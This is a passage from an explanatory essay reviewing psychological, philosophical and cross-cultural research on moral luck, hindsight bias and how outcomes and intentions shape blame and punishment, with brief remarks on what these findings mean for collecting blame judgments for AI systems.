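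Kneer and Machery's earlier studies, in *No luck for moral luck*, produced similar shares. In one story, a mother leaves her two-year-old standing by a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. She returns to find him either drowned or still standing there. In another, a toymaker doesn't test his new paint for lead, and either three children die or the paint turns out to be harmless. Among people who saw both endings, 87% blamed the mother equally in both, and 83% blamed the toymaker equally in both. The shares who assigned equal punishment were 64% for the mother and 55% for the toymaker.

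### Three remedies

Kneer and Skoczeń also tried three ways of reducing hindsight bias in people who judge a single case.

The simplest method was to ask for an estimate before revealing the outcome. A group of 175 people rated the chance of a flood at the farm, then read the ending and rated everything again, including the probability. Their first estimate only weakly kept the second from changing.

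Another 321 people took part in an experiment on imagining other outcomes. Some read the farm story with two possible endings and then learned which one had happened, and the rest read it with one ending. Among those who read two endings, the outcome no longer significantly affected judgments of probability, recklessness or negligence. It still affected blame, but about half as much as among those who read one ending.

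In the last experiment, 169 people read that the case had gone to court and that an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The effects on judgments of probability and negligence again became too small to be statistically significant. The effect on blame shrank but did not disappear.

The table shows how much a bad outcome raised blame and punishment in each design, measured as d.

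| Design | Farm: blame | Farm: punishment | Intersection: blame | Intersection: punishment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One ending, no remedy | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Both cases side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | under 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Estimate the probability first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Read about another ending | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| Expert gives the probability | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

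Seeing a second ending to the farm story reduced the outcome's effect by more than the table suggests, because the people in that experiment who saw only one ending showed an effect of 0.94 on blame and 1.22 on punishment. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, the second ending and the expert each reduced the effect on blame by more than chance would explain, but estimating the probability first did not.

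Imagining another outcome helped in the farm case, but a similar instruction failed in the Duluth trial. This is probably because the Duluth judge merely told people to think of alternatives, and they may not have done so. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in earlier studies where this approach succeeded, participants had to write down reasons or supporting facts for other outcomes. Kneer and Skoczeń made the task even easier by writing the alternative ending themselves.

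Even after reading the expert's figure of 5%, more than half of the participants put the objective probability higher, so a clearer presentation might help more. But the method gives a lot of power to whoever supplies the figure, since a wrong one could just as easily distort people's judgments. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that courts should admit such evidence only if it agrees with the scientific consensus. The same caution would apply to a company's risk estimate for its own product.

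### Negligence, blame and punishment

Kneer and Machery asked in more detail what readers thought the agent knew and believed. In a study of 566 people, those who read that the child had drowned did not think his mother had known or believed any more about the danger than those who read that he was fine. But they agreed more strongly that she should have believed an accident was likely, with an average of 5.72 out of 7 against 5.18, and they put the probability of an accident at 59%, compared with 47%. So the outcome changed how dangerous people thought the situation was, and they judged the mother by that view of the danger rather than simply projecting their own knowledge of the outcome onto her.

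In the toymaker story, these changes in perceived probability and negligence accounted for the outcome's effect on blame, as they later did in the farm experiments. They did not fully account for its effect on punishment.

Another approach is to tell participants how careful the agent was. In *They Should Have Known Better*, Nobes and Martin used a story about Cynthia, who drives through a large pile of leaves because her little brother asks her to. Under the leaves are either sticks or two children, whom she kills. Earlier experiments with this story had not said whether she was careful. Nobes and Martin told some of their 343 participants that she was not negligent, told others that she was negligent or reckless, and told the rest nothing about how careful she was.

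The driver's carelessness raised blame far more than the children's deaths did. The deaths raised blame by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and almost all of that increase came from participants who thought her more negligent, or more of a cause, when children had died. Participants who were told nothing about her driving judged her about as harshly as those who read that she was negligent. Readers seem to assume carelessness when an accident story doesn't say how the person behaved. This supports the suspicion that readers of Cushman's stories also assumed carelessness.

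Punishment depended on the combination of Cynthia's conduct and the outcome. When she was negligent or reckless and the children died, 71 of 89 people (80%) would have sent her to jail. When the children died but she had not been negligent, 14 of 41 (34%) would have done so. When she was negligent or reckless but only broke some sticks, 4 of 84 (5%) would have. A second study with 341 people had similar results.

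Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, returned to the homeowner who kills a man in an upstairs bedroom. In an experiment with 300 people, participants gave the homeowner 2 more points of punishment out of 10 when the victim was his daughter's boyfriend than when it was a burglar. This time negligence accounted for nearly all of the difference, even for punishment, probably because a man died in both versions and the outcomes were therefore similar. When the burglar instead ran away unharmed, the outcome again had a strong direct effect on punishment.

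Not every study finds that hindsight raises blame as well as estimates of probability. *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases* reports an experiment on secondary liability, where defendants answer for harm that someone else did. Hindsight raised estimates of probability but did not change perceived negligence or culpability. A higher estimate may not affect these judgments if people already think the defendant should have acted, or if the risk still seems too small to act on.

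Mediation analysis also can't rule out Alicke's view that blame comes first, since ratings of negligence and blame would rise together whichever came first. The order of the questions doesn't settle which does. Kneer and Skoczeń always asked about probability before negligence and blame, which could have prompted people to reason in that order, but Kneer and Machery asked for the moral judgment first and found similar links.

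The experiments that changed the supposed cause are better evidence. When an expert fixed the probability, the gaps in negligence and blame shrank. When Nobes and Martin told people that the driver wasn't negligent, blame fell sharply, whether or not children had died. These results fit the view that people derive blame from negligence. Alicke could reply that clear facts leave people with fewer excuses to blame someone they already want to blame. Even then, clear facts about risk and care would make blame less dependent on luck.

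### Lawyers and judges

Strohmaier and colleagues tested for these effects in 1,729 specialists in insolvency and business restructuring, most of whom investigate or decide on company directors' liability in their work. The specialists read about a new chief executive who tries to rescue a failing company with a risky plan. Some learned that the company then went bankrupt, and others read the case without an ending.

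The first of two studies used answers from 633 people across Europe. Those who knew about the bankruptcy rated the plan 1.4 points worse on an 11-point scale. They also held the executive more legally responsible, by 0.4 points out of 7, even though the other group had answered that question assuming the company would go bankrupt. Their estimate of how likely the bankruptcy had been was only slightly higher, at 52% against 48%. They had been told to ignore what they knew.

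So expertise did not make the specialists immune. It may have reduced their hindsight bias, since the effect on their estimates was d = 0.20, about half the usual size. But the researchers asked them to estimate the probability of only one outcome, whereas most studies ask people to divide 100% among several. That difference could also explain the smaller effect.

The pattern doesn't fit the farm experiments very well. The bad outcome made the harm seem only four percentage points more likely, which should not have lowered the plan's rating so much by itself. The specialists may have marked the plan down directly because it failed. They may also have taken the bankruptcy as a sign of flaws that a probability estimate didn't capture.

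Strohmaier and colleagues suspected that a desire to punish was partly responsible. They had asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, because stronger believers tend to be more punitive. Among strong believers, knowing about the bankruptcy worsened the rating of the plan by 1.8 points, compared with 0.95 among weak believers. This is some support for Alicke's view that the wish to blame comes first, but it is indirect because the researchers measured belief in free will and not the wish to punish this executive.

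The results are weaker evidence about judges than about lawyers, because only 73 of the 1,729 participants said that they worked as a judge. Some other experiments have found hindsight bias in judges, but in one from 2005, judges managed to ignore what the police had found in a search when deciding whether the search had been justified. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes a research paper that calls the evidence on judges' negligence decisions "sparse and mixed".

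### From short stories to real accidents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and rate on their own. Vignettes let researchers change the outcome and nothing else, which is impossible with real accidents. But they can't show how large the effects are when real people have been hurt.

The effects might be smaller in real investigations. Someone who reads about Ms. Russel doesn't know how high the river usually gets or what the forecast said, so they have little besides the ending to judge by. Investigators of a real flood would have records of both, and investigators of a car crash may have video and sensor data that show what the driver could see. They also have time to study the evidence. The insolvency specialists read a case of about 450 words, whereas people investigating a real bankruptcy can use the company's records.

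The effects could also be larger in real cases, because participants in these studies don't meet a grieving family, see footage of the crash or face criticism for being too lenient. Participants don't discuss the case either, and when Kamin and Rachlinski were writing, nobody knew whether a jury's deliberations reduce or strengthen hindsight bias. They add that most civil cases settle before trial, so lawyers and clients often use their own estimates to decide who pays.

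The stories also mostly compare a terrible outcome with a harmless one, so they reveal little about the minor injuries and near misses that make up much of an accident record. Most participants were Americans recruited online or people in Britain. The agents in the stories were human, so the results do not establish that people would reason the same way about a machine.

The experiments work because Kneer and Skoczeń had both farmers take exactly the same risk, so the flood was no evidence of how careful either had been. This is also the experiments' greatest difference from real life, where careless people cause more accidents and an accident is therefore some evidence of carelessness.

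## Whether it is a mistake to let outcomes count

If an accident is some evidence of carelessness, people may be right to blame unlucky agents a little more. But most people also accept what philosophers call the control principle, that people are morally responsible only for what they control. Frank couldn't control whether a child jumped in front of his car, so by this principle he deserves no more blame than Su.

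The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams each wrote an essay called "Moral Luck" about cases in which people seem to abandon the principle. Nagel's definition, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes for *Session 15*, is that moral luck occurs when we judge someone for what they do even though a significant part of it depends on things outside their control. The usual example is two drunk drivers like Hal, who hit a tree, and Peter, who killed a girl.

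People can feel a very strong pull to punish the same act differently depending on its outcome. Nautilus' *How the tension between mercy and blame shaped our legal codes* reports an early survey about Cynthia, who drove through a pile of leaves. When the leaves hid two children, 94% of respondents wanted her imprisoned. When there were no children, 85% wanted no punishment.

Some philosophers accept moral luck. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman argues that a reckless driver who kills someone really is more blameworthy than one who doesn't. Hartman also argues that if two corrupt judges would both take a bribe but only one is offered it, that judge is more blameworthy.

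### What people think on reflection

Kneer and Machery doubt that there is a puzzle to solve, because more than 80% of their participants blamed the lucky and unlucky agents equally when they saw both. They also asked an abstract question about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, where by pure chance only one of them causes a very bad outcome. Of 320 participants, 83% agreed that both were equally blameworthy, and 64% that both deserved equal punishment. These participants had already judged a pair of concrete cases, but about three quarters of a separate group who had not done so also thought the blame should be equal.

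Kneer and Machery think that people blame the unlucky more because they misjudge the risk when they see only the bad outcome, and that they correct themselves when they can compare it with a good one. They liken this to misreading "The old man the boat", which sounds ungrammatical until the reader notices that "man" is the verb.

A minority still blame the unlucky agent more, including more than a third of participants in the farm experiment. Some of them probably mean what they say. Kneer and Machery suggest that these answers may be statistical noise. But random errors should lead people to blame the lucky agent more about as often as the unlucky one, and average blame was significantly higher for the unlucky agent in both of their stories. Participants who rejected moral luck in the abstract also distinguished less between the two toymakers, with correlations of −0.28 for blame and −0.54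 for punishment.

The wording of the question may also matter. Cushman pointed out to Kneer and Machery that they had asked how "blameworthy" someone was, whereas his own questions had used "blame". Unpublished results from several researchers suggest that people pay more attention to outcomes when the question uses "blame". When the question is about punishment, a large minority lets outcomes count under any wording. Kneer and Machery don't find this puzzling, since punishment can serve purposes unrelated to what a person deserves, such as deterrence.

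Treating the side-by-side answers as correct raises a more serious problem. People who read about both toymakers learn that they took the same risk, but people who read about only one have to guess how big the risk was, and the outcome may be a reasonable clue. People could therefore reason well in both designs and still give different answers.

### An accident as evidence of the risk

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defends the use of this clue. Suppose a judge is unsure whether a certain drive had a 1% or a 10% chance of ending in an accident, and thinks the two equally likely. Before learning what happened, the judge's best estimate is the average, 5.5%. Bayes' rule tells the judge to multiply the odds between the two possibilities by how much more strongly one of them predicted what happened. An accident is ten times as likely at a risk of 10%, so the odds become

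(1 / 1) × (0.10 / 0.01) = 10 to 1

in favour of the higher risk. The new estimate is

(10/11 × 10%) + (1/11 × 1%) ≈ 9.2%.

If the drive had ended safely, the odds would have moved slightly towards the lower risk, and the estimate would have fallen to about 5.3%. So two judges who start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly can differ by almost four percentage points in their estimates for the same drive if they see different outcomes.

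The update depends on doubt. Let r be the unknown risk, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the judge's beliefs about it. After an accident, the estimate is

E(r | accident) = E(r²) / E(r) = μ + σ²/μ.

If the judge knows that the risk was 1%, σ² is zero and the estimate stays at 1% whatever happens. A long safe record has nearly the same effect. If the judge learns of 100 safe drives at the same level of risk, the 10% figure becomes very unlikely, and a later accident leaves the estimate at about 1.0%.

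The formula also shows how hard it is to prove that participants have made a mistake. Bayes' rule produces the gap between the two risk estimates in the bath story, 59% and 47%, if readers start with an average estimate of about 54% and a standard deviation of 17 points. That much doubt is unsurprising when a situation is described in a few lines. Both risk estimates look far too high for five minutes beside a bath, but that is a separate error from letting the outcome count.

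Hedden gives two reasons why a judge should have such doubts. One is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence the agent had. Jurors may hear a lot about a dangerous stretch of railway, but a long-serving employee will have seen things that a briefing can't convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment suggests that some of what the employee saw was a sign of danger.

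The other reason is that people can misread evidence even when they have all of it. In Hedden's example, someone analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version gives a probability of 0.999 that an exposed person gets the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is probably right.

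A critic might answer that an ideal reasoner would simply see what the evidence supports. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner should allow that they might have made an error. Besides, nobody calls people foolish for falling short of perfect logic, and people who know they fall short should use whatever clues they have.

*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, extends the argument to memory. It argues that people are often unsure how strongly they expected something, so if they trust their own judgment, learning that it happened should raise their estimate of how strongly they had expected it.

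Hedden calls the defence partial. People may raise their estimates by more than the evidence warrants, or do it to feel better about themselves. A higher estimate of the risk also doesn't always justify more blame. If a car crashes because of a hidden crack in the brakes, the crash is evidence that the drive was dangerous, but not that the driver could have known. Kneer and Machery similarly argue that negligence depends on the probability of harm when the agent acted, so even a reasonable change in someone's estimate afterwards doesn't automatically make the agent more negligent.

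Gerken (2024) replies in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* that psychologists have often already taken Hedden's points into account in designing experiments and interpreting the results, and that ample evidence for both biases remains. The most convincing evidence should come from experiments that tell participants the risk, because participants then learn little more about it from the outcome. The flood at the farm still raised blame when participants had the expert's estimate of 5%, but this isn't conclusive either, because they could reasonably wonder whether the expert was wrong.

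The dispute bears on whether people who collect blame judgments should hide outcomes from their raters. Hedden warns that hiding outcomes from jurors could make their verdicts less accurate. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, likewise argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision, and finds that courts have no consistent way of deciding when to treat it as such. The Bayes example suggests that hiding the outcome does the least damage when there is already a good estimate of the risk. If a company has recorded millions of trips under the same conditions, its raters lose little by not knowing how one trip ended. If the system is new and has no record, the first accident may be the best evidence anyone has, and the company should use it to revise its estimate.

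### Harm as a sign of a bad will

In *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, Levy (2015) also treats harm as evidence, but mainly of what was in the agent's mind. Levy thinks blame should match the quality of a person's will, roughly how much regard they have for morality and other people. Nobody can observe this directly, and people who do harm on purpose have good reason to call it an accident.

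Levy suggests that humans therefore evolved to take harm as a sign of a bad will. On this view, blame helped early groups cooperate by identifying members who were likely to cheat again. Mistakes had serious consequences, since by one estimate people in those groups didn't contribute as much as it had taken to raise them until about age 50. Intentions were the best guide to future cheating, but when they were hard to see, harm was a usable substitute.

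This would explain why the urge to blame Peter more persists after someone accepts that he was no more careless than Hal. Levy thinks the mechanism behind the urge doesn't respond to what we know, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them. This would also explain why people blame themselves more when their actions turn out badly, even though they know their own intentions.

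The theory also gives a reason to resist the urge. A substitute for information about the mind is useful only when that information is missing. In the puzzle cases, we know the two drivers had the same intentions and beliefs, so going by the harm can only make our judgment worse. Levy concludes that both drivers deserve the blame that fits the likely consequences of what they did. Both would deserve as much blame as people now give Peter if driving drunk usually killed someone, but only the lesser blame people now give Hal if it usually ended with a dented car.

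The psychological part of the theory has weak support. Levy relies on a study in which perceived intentions partly explained the link between belief in moral luck and blame. But the readers in Kneer and Machery's study did not think that the unlucky mother had known or believed more about the danger, only that she should have. Levy could reply that the inference is unconscious, which would make it hard to test with a questionnaire. Levy also faces Kupfer and colleagues' objection to Alicke, which is based on Cushman's data showing that outcomes have little effect on judgments of wrongness. Levy answers that blame depends on a separate mental process that develops earlier in childhood, but admits that the objection is still strong.

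The advice to judge by likely consequences doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. If an observer knows the risk and the agent's state of mind, the harm gives no further information about either, regardless of why people respond to it. For an agent who understands the risk, judging by likely consequences is also close to judging by expected harm.

### Punishing outcomes to teach care

People sometimes punish a bad outcome even when it gives them no new information. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, had 117 students play a game in which one player, the Roller, divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The fair die had a two-thirds chance of splitting the money evenly and a one-third chance of giving the Roller everything. The selfish die had the opposite odds. All the players had the odds in writing, and the Roller's choice of die showed what the Roller intended, so the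 roll added no information about the odds or the Roller's intention.

Thirty-one players could then add up to $2 to the Roller's money or take up to $2 away. Of these, 14 took account of which die the Roller had chosen, and 14 took account of how it landed. Another 31 players could keep the same Roller for the next round or switch to a new one. Of these, 24 took account of the choice of die, and only 8 took account of how it landed.

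The comparison is less clear than it looks, because 12 of the players who could punish or reward responded the same way whatever happened, most of them by always giving the full $2. When players who ignored both facts were excluded from both groups, 74% followed the outcome when punishing or rewarding, against 29% when choosing a partner. With everyone included, the figures were 45% and 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant until Martin and Cushman added the Rollers' answers about what they would have done. *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children's Partner Choice Versus Punishment* (Martin, Leddy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same split as the general pattern in adults.

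Some players may just have wanted to even out the money. But in an earlier version of the game, Cushman and colleagues found that people punished bad rolls more when the Roller had some control over the odds, so a desire for equality can't fully explain the punishment.

Martin and Cushman's explanation is that punishment teaches. An accident is a good moment for a lesson, because the person may not have realised that their behaviour could hurt anyone. Choosing a partner means predicting how someone will behave, and intentions are a better guide to that than luck. Martin and Cushman think that most people punish for retribution rather than to teach a lesson, but that the desire for retribution may have evolved because it changed how others behaved. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that punishing accidents may teach others when to "watch out", but also asked whether it might be fairer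 to focus on intent.

For this to work, the person must be able to act differently. *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) tested this condition with stories. In one, a doctor chooses between two treatments for a patient with hearing problems. One has a 66% chance of a full recovery and the other 33%, but the doctor can publish a prestigious paper if the treatment fails. The doctor picks the better treatment and it fails. In another version, the patient is allergic to a medicine that the worse treatment requires, so the doctor has no choice. Participants wanted more punishment for people who had freely chosen the better option than for people who had been forced into it, even though they rated the character of those who chose freely more highly. They also saw those who chose freely as more of a cause of the bad result.

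*The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a dissertation on this research, counts the reduced punishment as support for the teaching account, since no lesson could have changed what the forced doctor did. But the free doctor had nothing to learn either, and a doctor who responded to the punishment might choose the worse treatment next time. Martin and Cushman acknowledge the same problem in the dice game, where a Roller who picked the fair die had already made the best choice. They think punishing outcomes is a rough habit that works in most of life but fails in their experiment.

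Punishing harm automatically is most useful when intentions are hard to read. People who judged each case on its merits could fall for a false excuse, or stop punishing someone who stubbornly refused to learn, which would reward stubbornness. Automatic punishment would avoid both problems. But people may not punish so automatically. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* found that the kind of punishment people chose in a group game depended partly on whether earlier punishment had worked.

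### A lesson is not a definition

Even if punishing outcomes teaches people to take care, it doesn't follow that the punished act was wrong. Suppose the players in the dice game agree to fine the Roller $3 for every selfish split, without checking which die the Roller used. The Roller then keeps $2 after an even split and $1 after a selfish one. On average, the Roller earns $1.67 a roll with the fair die and $1.33 with the selfish die, so a Roller who keeps track will learn to use the fair die.

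The fines give good guidance on average, but they are unreliable for judging single rolls. A third of the rolls with the fair die still end in a fine. If someone used the fines as ground truth, labelling every fined roll "wrong" and every other roll "right", a third of the labels for each die would be mistaken.

When harm is rare, it also takes many trials to learn the average. In the earlier example of a car passing a school, we would expect 1 injury in 100,000 trips at 25 mph and 0.25 in 100,000 trips at 15 mph, which is far too few to tell the speeds apart. A learner that changed speed after every injury might well abandon the safer one, and an algorithm that learns from human rewards and punishments could make the same mistake.

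Someone who writes a rule of conduct has to say what to choose before anyone knows the outcome. This remains true even if Hartman is right that Peter deserves more blame than Hal, because the men could choose whether to drive but not which of them would hit a tree.

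## How blame differs between societies and groups

Most experiments so far have asked people in North America or Western Europe how much an innocent intention should count when someone gets hurt. People elsewhere may answer differently. If they do, a company that collects blame judgments in one country and sells its AI system in fifty will apply one group's standard to everyone else.

### Ten societies

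For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) questioned 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small communities that live mainly by hunting, herding or farming, including the Hadza and Himba in Africa and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

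Each participant heard four stories, in which a man takes someone's bag, poisons a village well, hits someone or eats a forbidden food. In some versions he does it on purpose, and in others by accident, for instance because the bag looks like his own. The remaining versions don't mention his intention but give him a reason to do it or a reason not to, such as seeing that the bag holds expensive things or nothing of value. These hints affected people's judgments about as much as plain statements of intent, so the researchers analysed the two together. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him. The three ratings rose and fell together, though none of the questions is exactly about blame.

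Across all ten societies, a bad intention multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. If half of the listeners would rate an accident above some point on the scale, roughly 83% would rate the deliberate version above it. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the forbidden food.

Intent affected people's judgments most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect on Yasawa or among the Himba. The Hadza and Himba thought poisoning the water was about as bad as an act could be, whether or not it was intentional. Live Science's *Right or Wrong?* quotes Barrett on the reason people gave: "even if you do it by accident, you should not be so careless."

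People who say this are calling the man negligent, which takes his state of mind into account and is how the path model expects people to judge unintended harm. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it dangerous to put anything into a shared supply. If so, the Himba and the Californians may agree that carelessness deserves blame and disagree only about how careful a person should be around a well.

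A second set of stories tested excuses for a man who hits another man. In two versions, he is defending himself, or he has to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. In two others, he has a history of mental illness, or he thinks he is breaking up a real fight when the two men are only playing. In the last, he believes that hitting a weak person is a good way to toughen him up, although his community disagrees.

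Every society accepted self-defence and the fire as excuses. The odds of a harsher rating were about 25 times as high for the other versions combined as for these two. Mental illness and the honest mistake largely excused the man in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not at all on Yasawa. No society accepted his having a different view of what was right as an excuse.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that these ratings can be compared across societies. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he argues that ideas such as "bad person" and "punishment" may not match from one culture to the next. The Yasawans gave mild ratings to nearly everything in the first set of stories, so they may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story was also about strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone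 else. Villagers there find it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a neighbour.

Barrett conceded in reply that differences in how people understood the stories might explain some or even all of the variation. But the Yasawans can't have been pointing to the middle every time, because they distinguished self-defence from an ordinary assault.

### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

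McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, returned to Yasawa with a more precise test that added stories about failed attempts to do harm. If people think an accident is worse than a failed attempt, they must be giving more weight to the outcome than to the intention.

The study compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians (Fijians of Indian descent) and 561 Canadians and Americans. Yasawans have what anthropologists call opacity of mind norms, which hold that nobody can really know what another person is thinking and that people shouldn't speculate about it. Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians live in close communities with strong family duties, but they don't have these norms.

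On a five-point scale, Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. The other groups rated failed attempts worse than accidents, by 0.85 points among Indo-Fijians and 0.50 among North Americans. Yasawans still gave some weight to intent, rating deliberate harm 0.29 points worse than accidents. The Indo-Fijian results make it unlikely that living in a society that puts the community before the individual alone explains the difference.

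In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadians listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them before they judged each story. Yasawans sometimes answered about ancestor spirits instead. After listing thoughts, Yasawans wanted almost a point more punishment for failed attempts than they did after listing actions. They now wanted to punish failed attempts 0.65 points more than accidents. The Canadians' judgments hardly changed.

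A few questions about thoughts therefore changed which of two acts the Yasawans would punish more. Their usual answers may reflect what they habitually notice, rather than a settled view that intentions don't matter. Ratings probably depend, then, on what the raters had just been thinking about as well as on where they live.

The Yasawans also doubted that the accidents were unintentional. Asked whether the person had acted on purpose, they gave answers that averaged about halfway between "on purpose" and "by accident". McNamara and colleagues note that belief in sorcery is common on the island, and that people may suspect a hidden intention behind a mishap. If so, some of the harshness comes from a different belief about what happened, and a Canadian who shared that belief might be just as harsh.

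### Chiefs and chairmen

Societies also differ over what counts as intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told Americans about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan without caring what it does to the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the plan helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Psychologists call this the side-effect effect, and some took it to be a basic feature of human thought.

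In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested Knobe's finding on 464 people with a similar story about farming. The leader in the story was a chief executive or a village high chief, depending on the place. In the United States, the results closely matched Knobe's. In Samoa and Vanuatu, people were more likely to say that the leader had helped intentionally than that he had harmed intentionally.

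The reversal is a tendency that not everyone there shares. About half of the Samoans and 42% of the participants in Vanuatu gave different answers to the two versions. Among those who did, 73% of the Samoans and 64% of those in Vanuatu said that the leader had intentionally helped but not intentionally harmed. They made up a little over a third of all the Samoans and a little over a quarter of all the participants in Vanuatu.

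Rank seems to be part of the explanation. When a chief's plan helped the environment, about nine in ten people in both Samoa and Vanuatu said he had meant to help. When the same plan came from a commoner, 42% in Samoa and 56% in Vanuatu said so. For causing harm, people gave the commoner a blame rating of 5.1 out of 6 and the chief 3.8. Robbins and colleagues suggest that blaming someone there implies punishing them, and chiefs usually decide on punishment.

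Rank had a different effect in the United States. When a chief executive's plan did harm, 92% of one group of students called the harm intentional, compared with about half of another group who read about an ordinary co-worker. But only 12 students judged the executive's harmful plan, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the person. Other samples were small too. Robbins and colleagues found no reversal among 21 people in a Costa Rican village that also has chiefs, so rank alone can't explain the reversal.

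### Does each culture have its own weight?

These findings could mean that each culture gives intentions the same weight in all its moral judgments, with that weight high in Los Angeles and low on Yasawa. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues defend a version of this idea in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*. They start from differences between societies in how much family ties govern people's lives, including whom they marry, where they live and whose side they take in a feud.

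Where these ties are strong, people have less choice about whom to deal with, so they gain less from working out who means well. Judging by outcomes may also help to keep the peace within a group. If loyalty to relatives is very strong, the intentions of outsiders may hardly count. In the ten-society data, Curtin and colleagues found that people relied less on intent in societies with stronger family institutions. They also searched historical accounts by anthropologists and found that 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule of strict liability, under which the penalty for a harm, usually a death, is the same whether or not anyone meant it.

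The correlation rests on only ten societies, which differ in many ways besides kinship. The explanation about outsiders also makes the result harder to interpret. If the people in the theft story are strangers to one another, villagers may give intent little weight when they judge strangers but judge a cousin quite differently.

Barrett, who had worked on both studies, and Saxe then argued that no society ignores intentions in every case. They think how much intent matters depends mostly on the kind of offence, who committed it and why people are judging it. One of their examples comes from Madagascar, where Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish clearly between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology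 and repayment, and killing it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and extra damages.

Societies with opacity norms may still take an interest in other people's minds. The Ku Waru people of Papua New Guinea say that only God can know a person's reasons, and in legal disputes they cite this as grounds for doubting what people claim to have intended. Ku Waru parents and children also talk about lying much more than North American families do.

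Americans sometimes ignore intentions when someone breaks a law with an arbitrary limit, such as a speed limit or the age of consent. Groups also get less credit for innocent intentions than individuals do. In one experiment, American students held a truck driver who hit a cyclist more liable if the trip was for business. In another story, the truck hit an unforeseeable nail and then injured the cyclist. People held the driver more liable if the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals.

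The statistics from the ten societies support each side about equally. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the effect of intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between offences (0.25). It also varied between particular combinations of society and offence (0.23). By this rough count, society accounts for about a third of the variation in how much people care about intent. Barrett and Saxe emphasise a larger figure for the combination of society and offence, 0.64, but it measures variation in how harshly each society rated each offence, not in how much intent mattered to the rating.

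People can also care about different parts of an intention, so a single weight for intention is too simple. In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016) wrote stories about Barbara, who plans to poison her husband at dinner. In one version, she is thinking about killing him when he dies of an allergy to another dish. In another, she pours the poison on purpose, but killing him is not her main thought at that moment.

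North Americans held Barbara more responsible than Chinese and South Asian participants did when she was thinking mainly about her goal. When she controlled the act but wasn't thinking about the goal, the Asian participants, if anything, judged her more harshly. Similarly, American men gave more weight to the goal, and American women to control over the act. A researcher who asked only whether "intent" mattered would miss these differences.

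Kupfer and colleagues try to explain both kinds of variation. Working out what someone meant takes effort and can go wrong, so people do it when they expect to gain from it. They gain more when they can choose their partners than when family duty determines who their partners are. Scarcity and danger also make people condemn harm more severely. On this account, cultures differ because people in some cultures face these conditions more often than people in others, and the same person can judge by intentions in one situation and by outcomes in another. Turkana cattle raiders in East Africa, for instance, discuss whether an accused deserter was a coward before they punish him.

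The theory fits the evidence well, but it would also fit a lot of other evidence. Researchers could use danger to explain why people in a dangerous place ignore intentions, or why they study intentions closely, since they need to spot enemies. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the drawbacks and benefits before looking at the judgments.

Kupfer and colleagues also question whether taboos are a special case. In newer experiments, people read stories about disgusting acts and harmful ones, with equally clear information about intent. Intent mattered equally in both, even in Iran, where purity is an important moral value. The weak effect of intent in the forbidden food story may therefore not apply to taboos in general.

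### Differences within a society

People in the same society can also judge the same accident differently. Monroe and Malle's partisans discounted excuses offered by an opponent, including accidents and good reasons such as self-defence, so even an excuse that all ten societies accepted can lose some of its force. Kupfer and colleagues cite Staples and Plaks (2024), in which people read identical information about wrongdoers from their own political or racial group and from another. They thought the wrongdoers from the other group had acted more intentionally and deserved more blame.

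People judge relatives and friends less harshly than strangers for the same act, and many think this is right. But they object to favouritism from someone whose role calls for impartiality, such as a professor who treats a relative better than other students.

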